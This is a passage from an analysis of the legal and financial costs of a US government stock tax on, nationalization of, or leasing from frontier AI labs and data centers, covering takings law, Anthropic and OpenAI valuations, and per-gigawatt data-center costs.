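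The economist Dean Baker takes the comparison with income tax further. In Avi-Yonah's account, Baker argues that the 21% corporate tax already makes the government a kind of partner that shares in profits and absorbs part of the losses. Baker would have companies hand over stock instead of paying this tax, and in the version published by the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), the shares would carry no votes. The Sanders tax, however, would come on top of the income tax. If a company earned $100 before tax, the government would collect $21 and have a claim on half of the remaining $79, for a total of $60.50.

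Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard fungibility, or whether one unit of an asset can stand in for another, as the most substantial obstacle. On the reading of *Eastern Enterprises* they discuss, a general demand for money is a tax, while a demand for a specific, irreplaceable asset is a taking. No court has decided whether a demand for stock is a tax or a taking. Listed shares are close to cash in ordinary financial practice, but that would be harder to say of shares in a newly separated AI division, and very hard to say of Anthropic's control shares.

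Courts have long accepted payment in property, so the larger uncertainty is whether Congress can set the amount of a tax in something other than dollars, as the Sanders bill does by taxing half of each company's equity. Congress could instead set the tax in dollars and accept stock as payment, but the Treasury would then need a defensible valuation of every company.

*Sharing the Algorithm* also says that a levy looks more like a taking when it falls on a particular person instead of a broad group, applies to a particular piece of property, or raises money for a particular purpose. The bill looks less like a taking because its fund would pay for a range of things, such as health care, education and direct payments to the public, and because its coverage is wide. But it demands a particular kind of property, which makes it look more like one.

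The Senate bill's threshold creates a further problem. Kades (2018), in *The Natural Property Rights Straitjacket*, generally defends Congress's power to tax but argues that the Takings Clause forbids dramatically different burdens on taxpayers in similar economic circumstances. Under the bill, a company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its stock. A rate that rose gradually with receipts would be easier to defend.

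Somin's point about control may be the strongest objection to the bill. A federal commission would vote the shares and place representatives on the companies' boards, who could put public safety or worker welfare ahead of the company's financial interests without liability. Sanders presents this influence as a main purpose of the bill. Avi-Yonah, who is sympathetic to the plan, considers its regulatory potential its key advantage and would add a golden share. Many taxes have regulatory purposes, but they do not normally give the government a vote in the taxpayer's business. A smaller levy in non-voting shares would have a fair chance of being upheld as a tax. The bill as written seems more likely to lose, although no precedent is close enough for a firm prediction.

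An ordinary cash tax would avoid most of this dispute because it raises money without acquiring any part of a lab. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security expert Bruce Schneier favors taxing AI to share its rewards and using other means to steer it. He mentions Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed excise on the energy data centers use.

### The apportionment problem

Even if the levy is a tax, it might be invalid for a different reason. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished direct taxes, which fall on persons or property, from indirect taxes, which fall on activities or transactions. Congress must apportion a direct tax among the states by population, so that a state with twice as many people pays twice as much. An indirect tax only has to be uniform throughout the country. Congress does not have to apportion income taxes.

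Apportionment would make the stock tax unworkable. Suppose the covered companies are worth $14 trillion and 80% of that value is in a state with 12% of the population. To raise $7 trillion, the Treasury could collect only 12% of it, or $840 billion, in that state. It would have to collect the other $6.16 trillion from companies worth $2.8 trillion.

Sanders's bill describes the levy as an excise on "systemically important AI activity," which would make it an indirect tax. In 1911, the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on doing business as a corporation, but that tax was a small percentage of income, while this one would be half of the company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think Sanders's levy could count as an excise but concede that it would probably look like a property tax in economic effect.

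The government could also argue for a narrower definition of direct taxes. A brief in *Moore*, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Amici Urge Supreme Court to Uphold Mandatory Repatriation Tax*, maintains that the founders meant only head taxes and taxes on real estate. The brief relies on a 1796 Supreme Court decision, but in 1895 the Court extended the category to many income taxes. The majority in *Moore* expressly declined to address taxes on wealth and holdings. If a court found the stock tax to be an unapportioned direct tax, it would strike the tax down, and the government would owe no compensation but would not keep the shares.

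### What the government would owe for half the stock

If the courts ruled that the stock tax was a taking but let the government keep the shares, compensation would cancel the saving. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion had to double its number of shares and give the new ones to the government for free. The old shares would then be worth $500 billion in total, and the government would owe their owners the $500 billion they had lost.

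| Outcome for a $1 trillion company | Owners' loss | Value of government's shares | Compensation owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts accept the tax | $500 billion | $500 billion | None |
| Taking, and the business keeps its value | $500 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Taking, and the law cuts the value of the business by 10% | $550 billion | $450 billion | $550 billion |
| Courts strike down the tax and cancel the shares | None | None | None |

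The second outcome would cost about $7 trillion across businesses worth $14 trillion, which matches the estimated value of the fund. The net cost would be close to zero, because the government would own stock worth what it had paid. The third outcome assumes that investors expect government directors to make the companies less profitable, and that courts apply the rule that the government can't profit from a fall in price caused by the taking itself. The government would then owe the owners $7.7 trillion for shares that would be worth $6.3 trillion once it held them.

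The government would have to pay the $500 billion directly to the old shareholders. If it paid the $1 trillion company instead, the business would be worth $1.5 trillion and the old shareholders' half would be worth $750 billion, leaving them $250 billion short. Making them whole through the company would take $1 trillion, which is also what the new shares would have cost at the old market price.

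Sanders's bill has no procedure for compensation. Musser describes *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court invalidated a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas and offered them no way to obtain payment. A court might block the stock tax for a similar reason, or leave the shareholders to sue for compensation. Congress could limit the government's potential liability by providing that the new shares would lapse if the courts found a taking.

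### Copying the model or using the patents

A government that wanted a lab's technology more than its business could copy the model weights and leave the company with the originals. Musser explains that the weights depend on trade secret law for protection. Copyright requires a human author, but weights come from a mathematical training process. Patents cover some AI inventions, but much of the progress comes from better data, more computing power and practical know-how.

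The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency proprietary data to register their products, and for some years the law guaranteed that the data would stay secret. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. It also held that the agency owed a company compensation if it used data submitted under that guarantee to approve a competitor's product.

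If officials published a model's weights or gave them to a rival, the developer would lose the secret and with it the property right, and compensation could approach everything the model would have earned. The loss would be much smaller if the copy stayed on a secure government network, because the developer could keep selling access and would mainly lose the fee the government would otherwise have paid. Suppose a willing customer would pay $4 billion for a year's unrestricted use, and there is a 2% chance of a leak that would cost the developer $100 billion. A price that covered both the fee and the expected loss from a leak would be about $6 billion.

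The developer could argue that copying the weights against its will is a taking, however carefully the government guards them. *Loretto* gives this some support, but it also shows that a successful claim may be worth little, since the usual payment for a cable installation under the New York scheme was one dollar. No court has decided what the government owes for a secret copy of a valuable trade secret. A license fee seems the most natural measure because it is close to what the owner has lost.

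Congress might try to avoid even that fee by requiring labs to deposit their weights as a condition of releasing a model, without promising to keep the weights secret. According to Musser, some scholars think a takings claim would fail without such a promise. Others think the government may not make a company give up its property in exchange for a license. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court also approved a system that required companies to arbitrate disputes over value before going to court. A similar system could help settle the price of a copied model.

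A separate statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, covers patents. If the government uses a patented invention without permission, or authorizes a contractor to do so, the owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation." This compensation is usually a royalty, and the owner cannot get an order to stop the use. The statute matters because it is doubtful that the Takings Clause protects patents. Musser notes that in 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a takings claim for government infringement of a patent, and that the Supreme Court has since called patents "public franchises."

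The statute also covers copyrights but not trade secrets, so it gives the government no right to obtain model weights. The statute could let another contractor use a lab's patented training method on federal work for the price of a royalty, but that contractor would still need the data, computers and staff to train its own model. Copying weights is quicker, but the copy goes out of date within months. A government that relied on copying would have to copy each new model and would still depend on private companies to develop the next one.

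### Waiting for the price to fall

Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) proposed in August 2026 that the government wait. They argue on Schneier on Security that investors may eventually decide OpenAI and Anthropic are not worth much. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their advantage within months. Competitors give away models that are only slightly less capable, and business customers are learning to use fewer paid services. If the two companies failed, the government would turn them into public agencies, running research like a national laboratory and computing like a utility. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers' pay would be brought into line with the civil service.

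The law is fairly simple when a lab has lost value for ordinary commercial reasons. If its stock had fallen from $1.4 trillion to $100 billion, the government could take the lab for about $100 billion. It would not have to pay for the lab's greater value to the public, which is what Schneier and Sanders want to preserve.

Even if a government acquired Anthropic's shares at a low price, the company would still be bound by its computing contracts. Mowshowitz puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. In a bankruptcy, the government could buy the assets it wanted and leave most of the obligations behind, but the proceeds would go first to creditors, and a long bankruptcy would give researchers time to leave. Civil service pay would encourage more of them to do so.

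The proposal could work for a government that wants to keep a useful service running after investors have given up on it. But a government worried about an unusually powerful model could not wait for a crash, because a lab with such a model would probably be worth more than ever.

### Regulating before buying

The government could also impose rules that reduced a lab's profits and buy it later at the lower price. Most regulation requires no compensation. In *Penn Central*, New York City had designated Grand Central Terminal a landmark and refused to let its owner build an office tower on top. The Supreme Court found no taking, in part because the owner could keep running the station as before and earn a reasonable return.

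AI regulation would often leave a lab in a similar position. A company could keep selling its existing products if officials delayed a new model for safety tests or prohibited some of its uses. Investors would also find it hard to claim surprise, because the companies have often warned that their technology is dangerous. Avi-Yonah suggests that something like the New Deal's public utility regulation may be necessary. Early forms of that approach gave officials continuing supervision and control over prices, and American governments extended it from railroads and power companies to ordinary businesses such as ice plants and hotels.

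A permanent ban on using a model would be harder to defend. Musser describes a separate rule under which the government must pay if it eliminates all economically beneficial use of a property. The two judges in the majority in *Philip Morris* both ruled for the tobacco companies but disagreed about whether that rule applies to anything other than land.

Musser notes that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without compensation. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied payment for oil facilities that the Army had destroyed in Manila to keep them from advancing Japanese forces. The government had already paid for the fuel and equipment it took for its own use. By analogy, the government might owe nothing if it deleted a model to stop an imminent catastrophe, but it would have a much weaker case for refusing to pay if it kept the model and ran it.

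Suppose new safety rules reduce a lab's value from $1 trillion to $600 billion, and the government takes the company a year later. If the rules had an independent purpose and applied to every developer, the government would probably owe $600 billion. If the owners proved that officials had adopted the rules as a first step toward the taking, a court could disregard the drop in value and award $1 trillion. Internal messages about lowering the price would help the owners prove this, as would rules that applied only to the company the government meant to take.

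If the government paid only the lower award of $600 billion, it would get a business worth about $600 billion, not $1 trillion, as long as the rules stayed in force. To gain the other $400 billion, officials would have to lift the rules after the purchase, which would help the former shareholders argue that the rules had never been about safety.

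## What market prices imply for the cost of the labs

A court that awarded market value would need a price for each lab, and Anthropic is the only lab whose own shares trade on a stock exchange. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion of its shares at $83 each in an initial public offering (IPO), and that trading on Nasdaq began on November 19. Seven of its suppliers bought another 313 million shares at the same price, bringing the total paid to about $119.5 billion. The best evidence of OpenAI's price is a private sale from March. The labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX have no share price of their own.

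### Which Anthropic shares to count

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and estimates of Anthropic's value differ mainly because they use different share counts. Before the listing, when the company expected a price of $70 to $78 a share, the estimates collected in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) ran from about $1 trillion to $1.45 trillion. The blog's own calculations ranged from $916 billion to $1.24 trillion, depending on the share price and whether they included stock promised to employees.

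Some of the confusion about Anthropic's market value comes from its share classes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class A and Class N shares carry the same economic rights, but Class N has no votes. Most Class N shares belong to business partners and generally become Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the two classes should be worth about the same. The control shares can be left out of the calculation. Financial data providers list only the 7.73 billion Class A shares and omit about 5.64 billion Class N shares, according to *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026). Counting only Class A shares at the December 4 closing price would give a company value of just $710 billion.

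*Anthropic, Adding it Up*, from the markets newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), gives the full share counts from the final prospectus. Anthropic has 13.37 billion issued shares, including the extra shares that the underwriting banks bought under their option. The diluted count, which adds shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, is about 18.14 billion. The promised shares include employee stock, shares that Amazon can claim under a loan agreement, and shares for matching donations.

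Headlines usually use the diluted share count without mentioning it. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which is the diluted count multiplied by $83. The issued shares alone were worth $1.11 trillion at that price. The $1.4 trillion valuation that Porcaro cited before the listing is roughly the diluted count multiplied by $78.

The right figure for a taking probably lies between the two, because the promised shares include several kinds of claim. Amazon has the largest. It lent Anthropic money through notes with a principal of $6.2 billion, convertible into 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. Some converted at the IPO, but a 12% cap on Amazon's ownership kept the rest from converting. The remaining 1.55 billion shares were worth about $142 billion on December 4, compared with about $5 billion for the loan behind them.

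If the government offered only to repay the loan, Amazon would have the better argument that it should also be compensated for the right to convert it. Anyone buying the notes would pay for that right, much as a buyer of the grain company's lease in *Almota* would have paid for the likely renewal. The two companies' accounts also support Amazon's argument. Before the IPO, Amazon carried all the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic carried them at $130.5 billion.

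Employee stock is harder to classify. Bot Mutiny found options on 1.77 billion shares in the November 10 filing. An option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, so its holder could claim only the difference between that price and the market price. There were also about 1.07 billion restricted stock units, which promise a share to an employee who stays long enough, worth about $99 billion at the December 4 price. The government could argue that employees had not yet earned these units, but canceling them would give researchers a strong reason to leave. A private acquirer can replace them with its own stock, but the government has no stock to offer and would have to promise cash.

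The 13.37 billion issued shares include 847 million that Anthropic has contributed to its Public Benefit Fund, which a wholly owned subsidiary holds. A government that bought Anthropic would also own the subsidiary, so it would be paying itself for those shares. Excluding them would lower the cost by $78 billion at December 4 prices, unless Anthropic had already promised them to charities.

### How much the valuation date matters

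Anthropic's first weeks of trading show how much the compensation would depend on the date of the taking. The table multiplies both share counts by six share prices.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Issued shares (13.37 billion) | Diluted count (18.14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | $1.11 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
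| November 19, close | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| November 20, close | $88.91 | $1.19 trillion | $1.61 trillion |
| November 24, midday | $76.42 | $1.02 trillion | $1.39 trillion |
| December 4, close | $91.88 | $1.23 trillion | $1.67 trillion |

The first-day prices come from ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which gives Anthropic's value as $2.01 trillion at the opening and about $1.75 trillion at the close. Those totals imply about 18.0 billion shares, slightly fewer than the diluted count in the table. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the second day's close, and Duprey gives the price on November 24, when the stock first fell below the offer price. The last price is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

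A rule that sets compensation at market value "on the date of the taking" does not settle whether to use the opening price, the closing price or an average, and the difference can be large. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and were trading at around $95 by 2:20 p.m., according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. On the diluted share count, that fall was worth about $300 billion.

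Later movements were nearly as large. The shares rose by 10.98% on December 4, so a taking that Friday would have cost $165 billion more on the diluted count than one at Thursday's close, and $280 billion more than one at midday on November 24. The rule in *Virginia Electric* would not remove ordinary market movements like these, so the government could save money by acting after a bad week. But it would have limited control over the timing, because a nationalization law would probably take months to pass and nobody could know what the shares would be worth by then. An average price over several weeks would be less arbitrary, if a court would accept it as the best evidence of value on the legal date.

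The difference is larger over a longer period. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026). By December 4 its diluted value was about $700 billion higher. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales, and a buyer of the company would get that cash. If the May valuation also counted promised shares, as private valuations usually do, waiting six months would have cost the government the remaining $585 billion or so.

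The shares move this much partly because their value depends on profits that Anthropic has yet to earn. Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter and the company returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue was still $16.96 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier, and the operating loss was only $567 million. The net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge, which arose because Anthropic records its convertible notes as a liability and they had become more valuable.

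At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion in revenue a year. Its diluted value on December 4 was about 25 times that. An established company might sell for 25 times its annual *profit*, and on that basis Anthropic would need to earn about $67 billion a year, roughly its entire current revenue. Investors can arrive at very different prices from the same accounts, depending on whether they expect growth to resume or fade. Duprey also points to rising interest rates; the ten-year Treasury yield reached 5.15% in mid-November.

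The government's experts' first complaint about the share price would be that few shares are on the market. The IPO shares are about 8% of those issued, and Duprey warns that more Class A stock will reach the public market. If the price fell as earlier investors sold, a taking before those sales would have cost more than one after them. Even so, the complaint would carry little weight against small shareholders.

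The other complaint is that the suppliers may have had reasons to buy besides the expected return. AMD's purchase fulfilled part of a commitment in a hardware supply agreement. Broadcom bought $1 billion of stock and stands to collect about $125 billion in rent from Anthropic over five years. A judge could reasonably give these purchases little weight, but that would hardly change the result, because the suppliers provided less than a quarter of the money and paid the same price as everyone else.

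### Cash, debts and computing contracts

Whoever buys a company's shares also gets its cash and debts, so the business itself is usually valued by adding debt to the value of the shares and subtracting cash. After the November sales, Anthropic had roughly $250 billion in cash, counting the $131 billion that Mowshowitz found in its first filing and ignoring whatever it has spent since. The diluted share count already includes Amazon's notes as stock, so they should not also be counted as debt. At December 4 prices, a government that paid $1.67 trillion would be paying about $1.42 trillion for the business and $250 billion for its cash.

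That cash has to be set against very large commitments to buy computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing of early November disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, with about half due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Around $214 billion of the total is for arrangements that Anthropic may be able to end or that depend on conditions not yet met. The total leaves out contracts with no fixed dollar amount, which the company expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. A week later an amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

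Investors knew about the $900 billion in commitments when they bought the shares, so the price already reflects them, along with the revenue that the computing is supposed to produce. Adding the $900 billion to the purchase price would therefore be a mistake. The debts would also remain Anthropic's. Like any shareholder, the government could lose its investment, but it would not have to pay the company's suppliers unless it chose to guarantee the contracts.

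The commitments would matter more if the government changed what the company does. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic does not use the capacity. If officials took over the company, stopped all civilian sales and could not cancel any of the commitments, the payments would average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. Not counting salaries, $250 billion in cash would last until about the spring of 2029. After that, the Treasury would have to provide the money or let the company default. The government could still use the computing capacity if it wanted it for its own purposes.

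Private owners face this risk too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company must order capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. To stay safe, the company plans for growth near the lowest tenth of what it considers possible. A takeover that drove away customers or researchers could push revenue below what even that plan assumes.

### OpenAI's last sale and its asking price

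OpenAI was heading toward a valuation of $852 billion after raising $122 billion in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That figure was still current in June, when CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* described the company's first step toward a listing. At that valuation, $122 billion would buy about a seventh of the company, but by December the transaction was nine months old.

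The more recent figures are asking prices. In September, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had hoped, so it lowered its target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that even the smaller round was not complete.

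A completed sale is better evidence of value than an asking price because it shows what a buyer was willing to pay. OpenAI also had a reason to set a high target, since a higher valuation lets it raise the same money by selling less of the company. The failed September target is evidence against a value of $1.4 trillion, and the December target is weak evidence for $1.25 trillion until investors accept it. If the round closes, a judge would probably prefer its price to that of the March sale because it is more recent, even though the round will involve less than 2% of the company.

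An appraiser could instead update OpenAI's March price using the change in a similar company's value. Excluding the new cash, Anthropic's diluted value rose by about 60% between its May round and December 4. The same increase would take OpenAI from $852 billion to about $1.37 trillion, close to the price investors resisted in September. This probably overstates OpenAI's value because the two labs compete for customers, so good news for one can be bad news for the other, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI and others in the third quarter. A range of $852 billion to $1.25 trillion seems reasonable, with the upper end less certain than the lower.

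Private valuations usually multiply the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, even though new investors often receive better terms, such as the right to be repaid before other shareholders if the company is sold. If OpenAI's March investors have such rights, its ordinary shares are worth less than theirs and the whole company is worth less than $852 billion. A court would have to value each class of shares separately. It would also have to direct a large part of the award to a charity, because OpenAI's nonprofit parent owns 26% of the stock, which would be worth $222 billion at the March price and $325 billion at the asking price.

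### Labs inside larger companies

SpaceX's valuations before and after its February 2026 merger with xAI give at least a crude estimate of xAI's value. The Inquirer put SpaceX at $800 billion in 2025 and at $1.25 trillion after the merger. If the merger accounted for the whole increase, xAI was worth about $450 billion. But the rocket and satellite business may also have gained value between the two valuations. If it accounted for half the increase, xAI was worth $225 billion.

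Even this wide range is out of date. SpaceX listed its shares in June and was worth about $1.95 trillion by November. If xAI's value had grown at the same rate as its parent's, it would now be worth between $350 billion and $700 billion. This estimate cannot be confirmed from the share price, because investors buy the rockets, the satellites and the lab together.

No similar before-and-after figure is available for Google DeepMind or Meta's lab, so any estimate would have to start from the parent company's value and subtract the value of its other businesses. A small percentage error in either number can produce a much larger percentage error in the estimate for the lab. For example, if the parent were worth $4 trillion and its other businesses $3.2 trillion, give or take 10%, the lab could be worth anything from $480 billion to $1.12 trillion.

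Comparing revenue does not work well either. An appraiser could apply Anthropic's ratio of about 25 times annual revenue, which would value a lab with $20 billion in outside sales at about $490 billion. But much of a corporate lab's work may go into the parent's own products, such as a search engine or an advertising system. The lab receives no market price for that work, so its revenue would depend on what the parent's accountants decided to charge.

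When the government takes part of someone's land, courts can also compare the value of the whole before the taking with the value of what remains. For Meta, this approach would measure how much less the company was worth without its lab. A lab with almost no sales of its own could still be expensive to take if it made the parent's advertising much more profitable. The parent could reduce its loss by buying similar models from another company, and the government's experts would argue that it should. The fall in the parent's share price after the announcement would be some evidence of the loss, but it would also reflect investors' fear of further takings.

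The government could avoid the valuation problem by buying the whole parent company, but the gross cost would be much higher. Buying SpaceX, for example, would cost nearly $2 trillion, and the lab probably accounts for less than half of that. The government could recover part of the money by selling the rocket and satellite business, although it would need to find a buyer for one worth more than $1 trillion.

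### Adding a control premium

Shareholders might also ask for a control premium. It is doubtful that a court would award one, for the reasons given earlier, but the government would probably have to offer one to get shareholders to sell voluntarily. Acquirers of listed companies often pay 20% to 40% above the previous share price. The table shows how much that would add to the cost.

| Lab | Evidence | No premium | 20% premium | 40% premium |
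|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share price, December 4, on both share counts | $1.23–1.67 trillion | $1.47–2.00 trillion | $1.72–2.33 trillion |
| OpenAI | Completed round, March; asking price, December | $0.85–1.25 trillion | $1.02–1.50 trillion | $1.19–1.75 trillion |
| Anthropic and OpenAI together | | $2.08–2.92 trillion | $2.50–3.50 trillion | $2.91–4.08 trillion |
| xAI | Change in SpaceX's value, February | $0.23–0.45 trillion | $0.27–0.54 trillion | $0.32–0.63 trillion |
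| Google DeepMind, Meta's lab | No separate price | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

The premium would add between $400 billion and $1.2 trillion to the combined cost of Anthropic and OpenAI. The percentages come from much smaller deals, in which a buyer often expects to cut costs or combine two businesses, so they may be a poor guide to what shareholders would demand from a government. Buyers normally measure the premium from the share price before any takeover news, so it should not be added to a price that takeover rumors have already raised.

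Adding the rows to the price of the parent companies would count some holdings twice. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $163 billion on December 4. If the government bought both Alphabet and Anthropic, it would acquire that stake with Alphabet and should not pay for it again. Amazon's Anthropic shares and remaining notes were worth about $320 billion, so if the government bought only Anthropic, a large part of the money would go to two of the country's biggest companies.

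Published estimates of the cost of nationalization are few and rough. A 2025 paper on four possible institutions for AI mentioned "costs in the trillions," which could mean $2 trillion or $9 trillion. The figures from Senator Sanders's office and the Washington Examiner are for half the equity in broader groups of companies. For the two stand-alone labs, "trillions" is now correct, but if both valuations fell by 60% from the lower figures in the table, the government could buy the labs for about $830 billion.

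## The cost of buying or leasing data centers

A government that wanted only computing power would pay far less than one that acquired the company. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a year of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure would cost about $40 billion, roughly 3% of the value of its issued shares on December 4. Officials could buy data centers, occupy them for a limited time, or order computing ahead of other customers. The price of occupying them is the hardest to predict because rents for similar machines differ by up to a factor of four, depending on how soon the customer needs them and for how long.

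### What the hyperscalers' equipment is worth

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, and their total capital spending since they were founded now exceeds $2 trillion.

Much of that equipment is old, so its book value (cost minus depreciation) is lower. Google reported that about 65% of its technical spending in the quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. The rest went to data centers, which it depreciates over seven to 40 years. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows yearly industry spending rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $777 billion in 2026, for a total of just under $2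 trillion. If every company divided its spending as Google did, and depreciated servers evenly over six years and data centers over twenty, the book value at the end of 2026 would be about $1.45 trillion. With a three-year life for servers, it would be about $1.2 trillion. Spending in 2026 accounts for at least half of either figure.

These totals include much that is unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and much of the rest went to its delivery business. Ordinary cloud customers also use many of the servers. But the totals leave out buildings that the hyperscalers rent. EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* reported that Meta alone has $279 billion in future lease obligations for AI data centers.

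Book value is also a poor guide to what a court would award. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip that first went on sale in 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 on one-year contracts. The chip's book value would have fallen over those months while its rent rose almost 40%. The owner could claim the higher market value, as the navigation company in *Monongahela* could claim the value of its tolls. If demand collapsed, the same rule would let the government pay less.

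### Estimates for one gigawatt

The industry measures AI data centers by the electricity they use. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor and can run several hundred thousand of the newest chips. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Its earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

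Other estimates are mostly higher. Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, use $50 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compares the broker Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion with Nvidia's own $50 billion to $60 billion, and notes that Nvidia's figure is probably for future chips. A range of $38 billion to $50 billion seems reasonable for a site built now.

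Epoch AI converts an up-front cost into a yearly one by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, r/(1 − (1 + r)^−n), where n is the life of the asset in years and r is the return investors require. The factor covers the asset's loss of value and the return on the money tied up in it. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, so $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year. With running costs, the total is about $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year. It would be about $13 billion if the chips lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

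Long-term rents are somewhat above that cost. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume a rent of $3 an hour per chip, or about $12 billion per gigawatt per year, and estimate that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 billion. Their assumed rent implies roughly 457,000 chips per gigawatt. OpenAI's 4.5-gigawatt contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, according to DIGITIMES, or $13.3 billion per gigawatt.

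Customers who need a large amount of computing within months pay far more. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that SpaceX charges $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt per year for capacity it can deliver in three to five months. MBI Deep Dives quotes a cloud provider that was negotiating deals of up to six months at $40 million to $50 million per megawatt ($40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt), presumably as an annual rate. Labs can afford such rents because, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, OpenAI or Anthropic can earn over $100 billion a year by selling access to its models on one gigawatt of recent chips.

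### Buying one gigawatt and leasing it

Suppose the government buys a new one-gigawatt site for $38 billion, with $24 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to buildings and power equipment. It borrows the money at 5% and spends $0.9 billion a year to run the site. The buildings lose value evenly over twenty years. The net cost of owning the site is the fall in its value plus interest and running costs.

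| Option for one gigawatt | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy: purchase price and running costs | $38.9 billion | $40.7 billion |
| Buy: net cost if the hardware lasts six years | $7.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Buy: net cost if the hardware lasts three years | $11.5 billion | $34.5 billion |
| Lease at the long-term rate of $12 billion a year | $12 billion | $36 billion |
| Lease at the short-notice rate of $30–50 billion a year | $30–50 billion | $90–150 billion |

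At the long-term rate, a one-year lease requires less than a third of the cash a purchase does, but owning has a lower net cost over either period. This advantage assumes that the government could sell the site for its depreciated value, and it nearly disappears if the chips wear out or become obsolete in three years. A $50 billion site would cost about a third more to own.

Leasing a site for a year at the short-notice rate costs about as much as building one. The three-year figure at that rate is probably too high, because other companies would have time to build data centers, which would lower rents. The premium exists because construction is slow, so an agency that could wait until 2028 would have little reason to pay it.

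Taking an existing one-gigawatt site would probably cost more than the $38 billion needed to build one, because its owner could argue for compensation based on the rent it earns. If the site earned $12 billion a year for six years and the buildings were then worth $9.8 billion, a buyer who wanted a 12% return would pay about $51 billion for it. If the owner could charge $40 billion in the first year because of the shortage, the price would be about $76 billion, twice the cost of construction. Both figures assume that rents don't fall as the chips age, which the government's experts would dispute.

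The cost of a larger program rises roughly in proportion to its capacity. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Oracle together cover about 11.5 gigawatts. Building that much would cost $437 billion to $575 billion, and renting it at the long-term rate would cost about $138 billion a year. The government might find willing sellers, since Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald.

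### How courts price temporary use

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry* that compensation for a temporary taking is the rent the owner could probably have obtained. *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945) is more useful for data centers because it shows which party's rent determines the compensation.

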